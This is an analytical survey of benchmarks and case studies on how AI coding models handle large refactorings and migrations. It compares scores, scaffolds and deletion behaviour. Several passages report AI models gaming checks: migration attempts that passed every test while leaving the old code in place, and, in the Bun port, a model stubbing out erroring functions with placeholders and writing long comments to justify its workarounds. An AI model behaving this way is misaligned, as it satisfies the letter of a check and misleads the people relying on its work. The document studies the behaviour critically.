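The most common failure was an incomplete refactoring. About 90% of the developer patches change 20 files or fewer, while about 90% of the patches by the two models examined, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, change 10 or fewer. The models often edited the central files correctly but didn't make the matching changes in calling code, configuration files or test data. In the shop example, a model might add a required setting to `amount_due` and update the checkout page, but not the script that prints monthly invoices.

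*SWE-Bench ProMax* attributes this to trouble keeping a plan together over many files, and explicitly not to trouble finding the right ones. The first claim is plausible, but the second is hard to accept in full. A model may miss the invoice script because it never searched for other uses of the function, and file counts can't distinguish that from finding the script and stopping anyway. Some of the missing edits also didn't lower the score, since outdated documentation doesn't make any test fail.

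Failed attempts usually took more steps than successful ones. The models would read files, make an edit, see a test fail, undo the edit and start again, without reaching any new part of the code.

### The same model with different tools

GPT-5.2 completed 70 of the 170 tasks in a scaffold called OpenHands, but only 37 in a simpler one called mini-swe-agent. Both let a model search, edit and run code, but OpenHands adds a richer environment with structured tools for editing files. In each scaffold, every model could use up to 300 steps and $10 per task.

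| Model | mini-swe-agent | Average steps | OpenHands | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 25 | 41.2% | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 100 | 38.8% | 118 |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 109 | 36.5% | 114 |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 155 | 36.5% | 141 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.5% | 85 | 32.9% | 100 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 26.5% | 58 | 19.4% | 51 |

GPT-5.2 ranks fifth of six models with the simpler scaffold and first with OpenHands, so a score like 41.2% measures a model together with its tools. Anyone who saw only the simpler scaffold's results would have wrongly concluded that the model could not do at least 33 of the refactorings. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, the higher score is the better guide to what the model can do.

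The step counts suggest that the tools weren't the only factor for GPT-5.2. In mini-swe-agent it stopped after 25 steps on average, with more than 270 still available, probably because it treated a partial change as complete. Stopping for that reason is closer to a disposition than to a lack of skill. GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 gained 14 and 16 points with roughly the same number of steps, so the better tools must have helped them in some way other than by making them take more steps.

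Gemini-3-Pro's TypeScript score fell from 14.3% to zero on 28 tasks. This looks more like a problem with how the model works with that scaffold than a loss of ability.

The effect also appears outside refactoring. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports results on a benchmark of repository issues. The small GPT-5.4-nano scored 37.4% with a bare command line and 52.1% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The full GPT-5.4 gained much less, going from 50.5% to 54.7%.

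### A benchmark that penalizes leftover code

Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* checks directly for old code that a refactoring should have removed. Its refactoring benchmark has 70 tasks from 10 projects in six languages. The solutions change about twice as many lines as those in SWE-Bench Pro and edit 1.7 times as many files. In 29 tasks the model has to break up code that does too much in one place, in 20 it changes an interface and all the code that uses it, in 14 it pulls shared code out into one place, and in 7 it moves code to a better location.

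A patch succeeds only if it passes the tests and meets every required item on a checklist that experts wrote for that task. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the patch and marks each item as passed or failed. One group of required items, called Artifact Cleanup, covers dead code, stale files and unused *imports*, the lines that load code from elsewhere. Another group covers damage, such as deleting a function that the model should have moved. A patch can therefore fail for deleting too little or too much.

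With mini-swe-agent, most models passed the tests on 65% to 75% of tasks. They met the full checklist less often, from below 35% of tasks for weaker models to about 55% for the strongest. Models rarely failed the checklist items about damage. A common failure was to copy code into a new shared module and leave the original in place.

This is an additive edit made in response to a request to restructure. The model must have read the original code to copy it, so failure to find that code is an unlikely explanation for the copy. If the same logic appears in several files, though, the model may have missed the other copies, and Scale AI's results don't separate the two cases. The benchmark's paper, *SWE Atlas* (2026), does report that models manage simple refactorings but struggle when the places to change are spread across the codebase. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* also reports that models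 succeed more often when they edit a larger share of the files that need to change.

The prompts may add to the problem. In the published example, the user asks the model to move the code that deletes a customer's domain into its own function, and to make "the minimal changes" outside the test files. The checklist requires the model to remove four imports that the old location no longer needs. A careful programmer would remove them, but a model that leaves them could be taking "minimal" too literally. Failures on such items are some evidence that the model doesn't clean up by default, but rather weak evidence that it can't.

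The leaderboard stood as follows on 22 June 2026:

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, extra-high effort | Claude Code | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | Codex | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | Codex | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high effort | Codex | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 35.6% |
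| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 33.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 32.2% |
| GLM-5 | mini-swe-agent | 24.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | mini-swe-agent | 21.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | mini-swe-agent | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 10.0% |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of nearly 7 points, and Scale AI ranks the top six as tied for first. Anthropic models hold the top three places, which could reflect some bias because an Anthropic model grades the checklists. The tests, however, don't depend on that grader.

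Scale AI also concludes that open models lag far behind closed ones. But the open models ran in mini-swe-agent, a generic scaffold, while nearly all the closed ones ran in their makers' own tools, where models search, read and run code 1.5 to 2 times as much. GLM-5 trails Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8 points on SWE Atlas, but trailed it by only about 2 points on SWE-Bench ProMax, where both used OpenHands. Much of the apparent lag may therefore come from the scaffold.

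On a random sample of 30 of the tasks, scores for Anthropic's Opus models rose from under 20% with version 4.1 to 45% with version 4.7 in eight months.

### Can a model pass by leaving the old code in place?

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 25 August 2026), which is unrelated to SWE-Refactor despite the similar name, tests larger changes. It has 20 *migrations*, each of which requires a model to move an entire project to a new language, framework, platform or build system while preserving its behavior. One task is to rewrite the C compression library zlib in Java. The models worked alone for 6 to 30 hours per task without internet access.

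As in SWE-Refactor, a model could pass every test by changing nothing. Adding more tests doesn't help, because the original project passes those too. Hong and colleagues call this problem *blindness* and describe copying the original code as an easy hack for passing the tests.

They therefore evaluate each attempt in three stages. First, a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and judges whether the migration took place. Then the new version must reproduce all of the several thousand results recorded from the original (130,118 across all the tasks). Finally, six coding models each get an hour to find an input on which the two versions behave differently, and must prove it with a runnable test. An attempt that passes the first two stages scores 40 points, plus 10 for each of the six models that finds no difference.

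Hong and colleagues ran eight models at various effort settings, for 520 attempts in all:

| Outcome | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Not migrated, and failed some recorded checks | 150 |
| Not migrated, but passed every recorded check | 30 |
| Migrated, but failed some recorded checks | 252 |
| Migrated and passed the checks, but a model found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three stages | 28 |

Claude Opus 5 at extra-high effort scored highest, with 47.0 out of 100 and 5 of 20 migrations fully accepted. In their best configurations, the other models scored 28.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol), 19.5 (Kimi K3), 15.0 (Claude Sonnet 5), 10.5 (GPT-5.6 Luna), 10.0 (Qwen 3.8 Max), 7.0 (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and 6.5 (GLM-5.2).

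The tests couldn't detect whether a project had been migrated, so about a quarter of the perfect scores were misleading. According to the judge, 30 of the 118 attempts with a perfect test score hadn't migrated the project. These were only 6% of all attempts, however, so "easy hack" overstates how often models do this. More than eight times as many attempts migrated the project and broke something.

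Some of the 30 attempts had removed the old code. Five of these were attempts to move cmark, a text-formatting library, from C to Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. The judge rejected them because the Rust followed the C line by line, including its manual handling of memory, and so lacked the safety that was the reason for the move. Tests can't detect this either, but the fault is in the design of the new code, not in a failure to delete the old.

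The judge is fairly reliable. Two outside researchers assessed 156 of the attempts and agreed with it on 140. Their sample included 15 of the 30 attempts with misleading perfect scores, and they considered only 2 of those 15 to be genuine migrations.

These attempts also don't show that a model was trying to cheat. The models were prompted to remove the old technology and never saw the tests. A model could have run out of time, or treated a thin layer of Rust around the old C code as good enough. Such a wrapper resembles Guard-and-Go on a much larger scale.

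Comparing effort settings gives better evidence about the cause. GPT-5.6 Luna left 11 of 20 projects unmigrated with no reasoning before its answers, but only 3 of 20 at maximum effort. Since this was the same model, many of the low-effort failures didn't come from a fixed inability to replace the old code. But attempts that migrated and then failed the recorded checks rose from 8 to 14, and none passed all three stages at either setting. With more effort, the model removed the old code more often but still had difficulty writing a correct replacement. GPT-5.6 Sol also left fewer projects unmigrated at higher effort, though Claude Sonnet 5 did not. Claude Opus 5 completed the migration in 88 of 100 attempts across all settings.

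Only 28 attempts were accepted, which reflects an extremely strict standard. Of the 340 attempts that migrated the project, 58% passed at least 99% of the recorded checks, but only 26% passed all of them. On one task, four models each passed all but one of 21,769 checks. They all failed the same one, which concerned the form of a web address. That error would break users' bookmarks, but a programmer could probably fix it in minutes. The models had no chance to fix it because they never received the results.

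None of these three benchmarks covers every leading model. Claude Fable 5, which ranks first on SWE Atlas, is absent from SWE-Bench ProMax and SWE Refactor Bench. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are absent from SWE-Bench ProMax and the June SWE Atlas leaderboard. None of the three includes a score for the model introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) or for any Gemini model after 3.1 Pro.

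### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

A much larger migration than any of these succeeded in May 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published on 8 July, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to rewrite Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language, not counting comments. Working as the only engineer, Sumner finished the Rust version in 11 days using about 50 *workflows* in Claude Code. Each workflow was a loop that gave work to many copies of the model, with up to 64 running at once.

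He first spent three hours with the model working out how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the resulting guide on three files. The workflows then translated all 1,448 files. One copy of the model wrote each file, two others looked for bugs in it, and another applied their corrections. None of the code worked at first, so further workflows fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests, until Bun's whole test suite passed on six platforms. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million individual checks.

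This is strong evidence that a model with good tools can preserve a very large program's behavior through a complete rewrite. The conditions were far more favorable than in SWE Refactor Bench. The models could run the tests and fix what failed, and an expert watched the process and corrected it. The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices, compared with about $144 per task for the most expensive configuration in SWE Refactor Bench.

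Even so, the new version had 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an `assert`, a check that the program always runs. The model translated this as `debug_assert!`, which Rust leaves out of release builds along with everything inside it. The file was therefore never added to the list, and some web pages stopped updating properly during development. An error like this would be enough to reject the port under SWE Refactor Bench's strict standard.

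When Sumner asked the model to get all the parts of the program to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the copies of the model that reviewed its work to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within a few hours. The model went on to produce a version that passed the full test suite, so it had evidently been capable of more than placeholders. Its first approach satisfied the literal request with less work, and one change to the prompt was enough to shift it. This is one engineer's recollection, with no comparison run, but it fits the pattern of a model having an ability it doesn't use by default.

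Sumner discloses at the top of his account that he has an interest in the outcome. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells both the model and the coding tool he used. Nobody has independently checked his estimate that the job would have taken three engineers about a year. Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed that the new Bun is in use by searching the copy of Claude Code on his own computer in July, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files. His search doesn't show how many regressions remain undiscovered.

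The port is weak evidence about whether models can simplify code, because Sumner deliberately avoided simplification. He wanted the Rust to look like a direct translation, with the same architecture and as few changes in behavior as possible, so that his team could still recognize it. The models replaced the Zig because the plan called for it, and didn't have to decide which parts of Bun were obsolete. This approach is close to what the judge in SWE Refactor Bench rejected in the cmark attempts, although it was a sensible way to reduce risk for Bun. Sumner mentions workflows that removed duplicate code and tidied up, but doesn't say how much they deleted. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, and he expects the team to refactor it gradually after the release.

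## The same refactoring specified or left open: CodeTaste

Before the Bun port began, Sumner had decided what the models should replace and what the result should look like. The tasks in SWE-Refactor, SWE-Bench ProMax and SWE Atlas also come with a description of the change. CodeTaste, a benchmark that Thillen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests models on 100 large refactorings by human developers, each with and without such a description. In the *Instructed Track*, the model gets a detailed description of the refactoring, averaging about 1,900 characters. In the *Open Track*, it gets only a focus area of about 38 characters, such as "Improve internal organization and naming".

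On the same code, GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% with the description and 7.9% without it. Some of the evidence supports the conclusion that the model can restructure code well but by default prefers not to, though the gap between these two scores is weaker support for it than it looks.

### How Thillen and colleagues built the tasks

Thillen and colleagues searched the public history of popular projects for commits that edited at least 45 files and whose messages contained words like "deduplicate" but not "fix". A small language model then rated how likely each commit was to be a refactoring. The final 100 commits come from 87 projects in six programming languages. They change 91.5 files and 2,605 lines on average, which makes these tasks several times larger than those in SWE-Bench ProMax.

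Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each detailed description from the commit message, the developers' discussion and the developers' patch, so the description contains their design. A model then shortened each description to a focus area, and Thillen and colleagues read all 100 focus areas to make sure that none revealed the refactoring. The models being tested could run the project's tests, but they had no access to the project's history and only restricted access to the internet.

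### Rules for new code and rules for old code

Thillen and colleagues use *static rules* to check which refactoring a patch performed. These are search patterns that match the structure of code without running it. An *additive rule* describes a pattern the refactoring should introduce, and a *reductive rule* describes one it should remove.

One of the simplest tasks comes from gqlgen, a tool written in Go. Go programmers used to write `interface{}` for a value of any type, and newer versions of the language let them write `any`. The developers replaced the old form everywhere. An additive rule might match functions that take a parameter of type `any`, and a reductive rule might match functions that still take an `interface{}`.

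Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules too, without seeing the developers' version. The software accepted an additive rule only if it matched nothing in the original code and at least one place in the developers' version. For a reductive rule, it required the reverse. The average task has about 18 additive rules and 63 reductive ones.

The *alignment score* of a patch combines the rules with the tests:

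$$\mathcal{A}=\text{PASS}\times\frac{\text{additive rules with a match}+\text{reductive rules with no match}}{\text{all rules}}$$

PASS is 1 if the patched project has no more failing tests, and no fewer passing ones, than the original and the developers' version had across repeated runs, and 0 otherwise. Unchanged code therefore scores zero, and so does a patch that meets every rule but breaks the program.

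### Scores with and without the description

The Open Track has three modes. In the first, the model edits the code directly. In the second, it writes a plan from the focus area, and a fresh run of the same model carries out the plan. In the third, it writes five different plans, and an *oracle*, a second model that has read the full description, picks the one closest to what the developers did.

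| Model | Instructed | Open, direct | Open, with a plan | Open, oracle picks the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Scores are low in the Open Track because the patches meet few of the rules, not because they break the programs. GPT-5.2 met 89.0% of the rules when it had the description and 10.6% when it worked directly from the focus area. Its patches passed the tests on 87 of the 100 tasks without the description, compared with 76 with it, probably because it changed only a third as many lines.

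With the description, the other models lost many points because their code failed tests. Sonnet 4.5 met 67.0% of the rules but passed the tests on only 43 tasks. In the case studies, it ran search-and-replace commands across whole folders, which sometimes left the code inconsistent, while GPT-5.2 made many small, targeted patches. GPT-5.2's approach was expensive, averaging $5.17 per task, and it hit the $11 spending limit on 14 tasks, so its 69.6% may understate what it could do with a higher limit.

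By Harding and Sharadin's standard, then, GPT-5.2 has the ability to carry out a refactoring across dozens of files, including removing old code, when it is given the design. Memorization is probably not the main reason it succeeds. All 100 refactorings are public, but a model that remembered the developers' changes should also have done better when given only the focus area.

The official CodeTaste leaderboard lists only these five models, and none of them is near the top of SWE Atlas. The results may not hold for newer models.

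### Old code that survives a clear instruction

Even with the full description, most of the models met more of the additive rules than of the reductive ones. The line counts below exclude documentation, configuration and comments.

| | Additive rules met | Reductive rules met | Lines added | Lines removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 100% | 100% | 931 | 1,023 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 88.7% | 974 | 1,005 |
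| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 75.6% | 69.0% | 510 | 536 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 62.6% | 1,011 | 511 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 75.2% | 58.9% | 540 | 461 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 56.6% | 30.6% | 785 | 346 |

Part of Sonnet 4.5's 16-point gap comes from the scoring, because an additive rule needs only one match anywhere in the project, while a reductive rule needs every match to be gone. The rest may be deletion avoidance.

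Suppose an old pattern occurs in $n$ places, and a model replaces each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting the additive rule is $1-(1-p)^n$, and its chance of meeting the reductive rule is $p^n$. With ten places and $p=0.95$, the model almost certainly meets the additive rule but has only a 60% chance of meeting the reductive one, even though it has no preference for old code and misses only one place in twenty on average. If $p$ rises to 0.99, the chance of meeting the reductive rule rises to 90%, so GPT-5.2's tiny gap could just mean that it is a little more thorough.

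On gqlgen, for example, Sonnet 4.5 was given only the focus area and replaced `interface{}` with `any` in about 193 files. It met all 17 additive rules but failed 6 of the 73 reductive ones because it left the old form in a few places, which doesn't suggest a reluctance to delete.

The line counts don't have this problem. A replaced line counts once as an addition and once as a removal, so a model that misses some places lowers both totals by the same amount. Sonnet 4.5 added more lines than the developers did and removed half as many. Its edits were about as well targeted as the developers' edits. Reductive rules matched 61% of the lines it removed, against 54% for the developers, and additive rules matched 39% of the lines it added, against 42%. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 often wrote the new code without removing the old code, as models did on SWE Atlas. Deletion recall would settle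 this, but CodeTaste reports only totals.

General skill doesn't explain the imbalance very well. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini has almost the same alignment score as Sonnet 4.5, yet it removed slightly more lines than it added. The cause could be a preference learned in post-training. It could also be the scaffold, since both OpenAI models ran in Codex while Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code. However, MiniMax M2.7 also ran in Claude Code and had a much smaller imbalance.

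But the imbalance may not be a stable trait of Sonnet 4.5. In the Open Track, it added 462 lines and removed 467 on average. With a plan it added 911 and removed 1,326, and with an oracle-chosen plan it added 1,905 and removed 645. Such large differences suggest that a few enormous patches skew the averages, and Thillen and colleagues give no margins of error for the line counts.

The gap between the rules also reverses in the Open Track, where all five models met a larger share of the reductive rules than of the additive ones in every mode. Thillen and colleagues take this to mean that models find it easier to spot and remove a bad pattern than to reproduce the developers' replacement. The scoring contributes here too, since a model can meet a reductive rule whatever it replaces the old code with, while an additive rule requires something close to the developers' design. Thillen and colleagues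 had tried to filter out additive rules that enforce arbitrary choices, but when a human expert checked a sample, 5 of the 19 rules that had survived the filter still seemed too restrictive.

### A shim in place of 178 edits

The clearest additive edit in CodeTaste comes from the AWS CLI, Amazon's command-line tool for its cloud services. Its tests use *mocks*, stand-in objects that imitate things like a remote server. The project got its mocks from an outside package called `mock`, although Python had since gained a built-in version. The developers switched to the built-in version and changed the import in 178 test files. A typical change looks like this:

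```python
# before
import mock

# after
from tests import mock
```

The focus area was "Update test mocking dependencies". Working directly from it, GPT-5.2 updated two shared files and added a *compatibility shim*, a small piece of code that lets old code keep working after something underneath it has changed. A simplified sketch of the idea:

```python
import sys
from unittest import mock

sys.modules["mock"] = mock
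```

When Python imports a module, it first checks a table of modules it has already loaded. The last line adds the built-in version to that table under the old package's name, so every `import mock` then gets the built-in version. GPT-5.2 left all 178 test files unchanged and met 3.1% of the rules.

The shim is a reasonable answer to the literal request, because the tests can now use the built-in version. But the test files still appear to import an outside package that they no longer use, and the next programmer has to discover the shim to understand why the tests work. The edit resembles Guard-and-Go, except that it adds a redirect instead of a condition.

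Other solutions were possible with this request. Sonnet 4.5 got the same short request and edited 144 of the 178 files. It still met only 15.6% of the rules, partly because it imported the mocks directly from Python's library instead of through the project's shared file. Thillen and colleagues concede that this penalty is "a bit harsh".

When GPT-5.2 had to write a plan first, it migrated the test files, met 60.9% of the rules and passed the tests. With the detailed description, it met 81.3% of the rules. GPT-5.2 could therefore do the migration, and because it wrote the plan itself, it could also choose the migration from the focus area alone. By default, it did something else. This contrast is some of the most direct evidence for a disposition in CodeTaste.

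It is also one task with one reported run in each mode, so GPT-5.2 might have migrated the files on a second direct attempt, or written a shim after a second plan. Thillen and colleagues list workarounds as one of four failure modes they saw in the Open Track, but they don't say how common any of them was. The other three were fixating on something conspicuous but minor, breaking the code with sweeping commands, and working on a different part of the system.

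### What planning changes

The direct and planning prompts differ in more than the order of work. In direct mode, the model receives an instruction to perform "the task" in its entirety by editing the code. With the planning prompt, it must explore the code in depth and write a concrete "refactoring plan", making all the design choices itself. That wording identifies refactoring as the goal, whereas a focus area like "Update test mocking dependencies" does not. The second run then starts from detailed instructions, much as in the Instructed Track.

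None of this reveals to the model what the developers chose, so if scores rise, the model must have had some ability to choose that it wasn't using. GPT-5.2's score rose from 7.9% to 15.1%. It edited 1,672 lines per task, up from 632, and still passed the tests on 87 tasks.

The effect on the other models was uneven. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini gained a few points but broke more programs. MiniMax M2.7's score fell by half. Qwen3 stayed at about 2%, and the number of tasks on which it passed the tests dropped from 58 to 35. The average gain across the five models was only 2.2 points. Even GPT-5.2's improvement is only suggestive, because its two scores have margins of error of 4.0 and 5.6 points, and Thillen and colleagues tested for significant differences only between models, not between modes.

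CodeTaste's four case studies also gave mixed results. Planning helped both models on the AWS CLI but hurt both on gqlgen. There, GPT-5.2 replaced every `interface{}` when working directly, but after planning it reached its spending limit and met only 78.9% of the rules. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 93.3% to 63.3% with planning because it never regenerated the files that another program produces. On Bytebase, a database tool, both models scored zero with and without a plan.

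The fourth case is Mockito, a Java testing library, where the focus area was "Improve internal organization and naming". The developers had divided one large package (a folder of related classes) into five and renamed several central classes. Without a plan, both models corrected misspelled class names. GPT-5.2 also kept the misspelled names available through wrappers marked as deprecated. This is another additive edit, but it is common in libraries because users may depend on the old names. Thillen and colleagues cite Mockito as a case where planning led to architectural thinking, but they also report that both models still made only superficial edits after writing a single plan.

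The larger change came when GPT-5.2 wrote five plans and the oracle chose one. GPT-5.2 then moved the classes into all five packages, across more than 60 files, and the project still compiled. It left out the renamings and met 22.5% of the rules. GPT-5.2 could evidently come up with the idea of splitting the package, though it didn't do so at first.

The oracle can't be used in practice because it needs the developers' actual refactoring to choose a plan, but it can show whether a model's proposals ever include that refactoring. GPT-5.2's sometimes do, but even the closest of its five plans led to patches that met only 25.5% of the rules on average, compared with 89.0% when it had the description. Sonnet 4.5 did no better with the oracle than with a single plan. When Thillen and colleagues added that single plan to the oracle's options, Sonnet 4.5's estimated share of rules met rose from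 17.3% to 21.7%, which suggests that its five plans were worse than the single one and that the oracle wasn't choosing badly.

### A short request has many good answers

On Bytebase, the focus area was "Refactor routing system". In a web application, *routing* decides which page or piece of code handles each address. The developers had standardized the names of route constants across 51 files of browser code. Sonnet 4.5 reorganized the routing code on the server, and GPT-5.2 removed an old method and an old type from the browser's router. Neither patch met any of the rules, but both models met all of them when given the detailed description.

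GPT-5.2's patch is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to delete, because the model removed the old method even though nobody had pointed it out. The patch scored zero because the developers had done something different.

Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures agreement with the original developers and doesn't capture every valid refactoring. They also can't say how well another person would score. A second programmer who knew the project and got the same three words might well have chosen the server. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the 7.9% whether the models made bad choices or just different ones.

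The tasks whose focus area nearly states the intended refactoring support this reading. For gqlgen, the focus area was "Modernize type declarations across the codebase", and GPT-5.2 met every rule without a plan. One fully successful task adds one percentage point to an average over 100 tasks, so a few tasks like gqlgen could account for most of GPT-5.2's 7.9%.

But different, equally good choices can't fully explain the results. Correcting a few misspellings does very little to improve Mockito's internal organization, whether or not the developers' five packages were a good solution. A model might stop there because it prefers small, safe edits, or because it can't identify what is wrong with the larger structure. In the second case, more willingness to restructure wouldn't help.

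The comparison between models suggests that choosing well is partly a skill. GPT-5.2's alignment score was significantly better than only Qwen3's in direct mode, but significantly better than all four other models' with five plans and an oracle. Asking for five different refactoring plans mainly helped GPT-5.2, which was also the best at carrying out a specified refactoring. It should have helped every model if a shared habit of making small edits were the only obstacle. Part of GPT-5.2's advantage comes from execution, because it breaks fewer programs, but its patches also met more of the rules.

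### Earlier evidence on finding what to refactor

An older experiment, *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring*, tests some of these steps separately. It used 180 refactorings from Java projects, 20 of each of nine types. The researchers took each file as the developers had left it and undid one refactoring by hand, so every file contained one known opportunity for refactoring. They gave the files to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with increasingly specific prompts.

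| What the prompt contained | Opportunities found, of 180 | Inline Method only, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A general request to look for refactorings | 28 (15.6%) | 3 |
| The type of refactoring | 94 (52.2%) | 7 |
| The type, the reason for it and an example | 120 (66.7%) | 12 |
| All of that, with less code to search | 156 (86.7%) | 20 |

Thillen and colleagues cite the low figure in the first row as evidence that models struggle to identify refactorings. But the researchers also examined a sample of GPT-4's and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro's responses to the general request, and they judged 86 of 112 suggested refactorings to be beneficial. Often the models had found a worthwhile change other than the one the researchers had undone. The improvement in the second row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that makes more suggestions will find the target refactoring more often.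 GPT-4 made 731 suggestions of the named types, and reviewers rejected 230 of them as unnecessary.

When left to choose, the models did lean toward creating new units of code. Of the 80 sampled suggestions that belonged to the nine types, 58 were extractions and only 4 were inlinings. But 35 of the extractions were meant to reduce duplication, so this isn't quite a preference for more code. Inability doesn't explain why inlining was so rare, because when the prompt told GPT-4 which method to inline, reviewers rated 19 of its 20 solutions at least as good as the developers'.

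Some of the misses look like plain failures of understanding. In Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, a constant called `MAX_CAPACITY` had the value 16, and the code used it like this:

```java
capacity = Math.max(capacity, MAX_CAPACITY);
```

`Math.max` returns the larger of two numbers, so the capacity can never fall below 16. The constant is a minimum, and the developers renamed it `MIN_CAPACITY`. GPT-4 missed this even with the most specific prompt and described the old name as a clear one for a maximum. The prompt included an instruction to look for poor names, so a preference for leaving code alone probably doesn't explain the mistake. GPT-4 seems to have read the name without working out what the line does.

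### When the request names the problem but not the solution

*SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on requests that fall between CodeTaste's two tracks. A *code smell* is a sign of poor design, such as a method that mostly uses another class's data. The researchers had a model introduce 294 smells of seven types into clean code from seven well-known Python projects, and used the original code as the reference solution.

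Half of the requests are *guided*, meaning they name the smell and the file. The other half are *targeted* and also name the class or method. A model given a guided request still has to find the faulty code. In both settings, it has to work out the new structure itself.

Lin and colleagues compare the two settings using a set of scores. These apparently come from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, since the averages for tests and for finding the right code match its overall results. The model edited the right class or method in 67% of cases with guided requests and 88% with targeted ones. Refactoring quality, which another model rated from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.44 to 0.50, and it fell slightly on the hardest tasks.

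Telling GPT-5-mini where the problem was therefore helped it edit the right code but did little to improve the result. In CodeTaste, the full description raised the share of rules GPT-5.2 met from 10.6% to 89.0%. The models and the scoring differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the contrast is that CodeTaste's description also supplies the new design. If so, a model that does badly without the description may lack design skill more than willingness to refactor.

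The best combination in SmellBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the scaffold Qwen Code, passed the tests in 94% of cases but scored only 0.50 for eliminating the smell. On the judge's scale, a score of about 0.5 means that the model fixed the most obvious location but left related remnants untouched. The original code scored 0.97. The judge is a language model, and Lin and colleagues ran each combination only once, with a 20-minute limit that many attempts exceeded. They also warn that the projects may contain other smells. A model that fixed one of those in response to a guided request could lose points for a useful refactoring, as in CodeTaste's Open Track.

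One observation by Lin and colleagues does concern default behavior. GPT-5-mini didn't consistently process more text on guided requests than on targeted ones, although it had more to find. When they read the records of its work, they saw that it quickly settled on a plausible location and started editing. It could have searched longer, but they didn't test whether it would then have found the right method more often.

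## Deletion nobody asked for: model patches on SWE-bench Verified

Even the vaguest requests in CodeTaste asked for an improvement to the code. A bug report usually describes only what goes wrong and leaves the programmer to decide whether to add, replace or remove code, so bug reports are a good place to look for a default habit. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran two experiments on the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. In one, they compared the lines deleted by models with those deleted by developers. In the other, they added tests that fail if the developers' main deletion is missing.

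### Counting deleted lines

The patches in the first experiment come from five entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard: GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi-K2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Salesforce's SAGE. The entries date from July to November 2025. All five used the OpenHands scaffold, which makes the models easier to compare because scaffolds also affect the patch. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared SWE-Agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, with Agentless, which takes it through a fixed sequence. SWE-Agent's patches were longer and changed more files, while Agentless's were closer to the developers' patches. The results for OpenHands may therefore not hold for other scaffolds.

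A *reference deletion* is a line that the developer patch removes from a non-test Python file. Ebrahimi and colleagues exclude lines that the patch puts back in the same function, class or module, since those lines only moved. Of the 500 tasks, 377 have at least one reference deletion. Changed lines also count, so the developer may have replaced a line rather than removed obsolete code.

Let $G_t$ be the set of reference deletions in task $t$, and $M_{t,m}$ the set of lines that model $m$ deletes. Deletion recall is

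$$R_{t,m}=\frac{|G_t\cap M_{t,m}|}{|G_t|}.$$

A model gets credit only for deleting the line at the same location, not for deleting identical text elsewhere. *Deletion precision* has the same numerator but divides by $|M_{t,m}|$, so it is the share of the model's deletions that the developers also made. The table gives averages over the 197 tasks that all five models solved and the 57 that all five failed, and leaves out the 123 with mixed results.

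| Model | Recall, solved tasks | Precision, solved tasks | Recall, failed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.7% | 74.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 69.3% | 29.9% |
| Salesforce SAGE | 68.0% | 66.2% | 27.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.5% | 70.7% | 24.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 65.2% | 70.6% | 19.8% |

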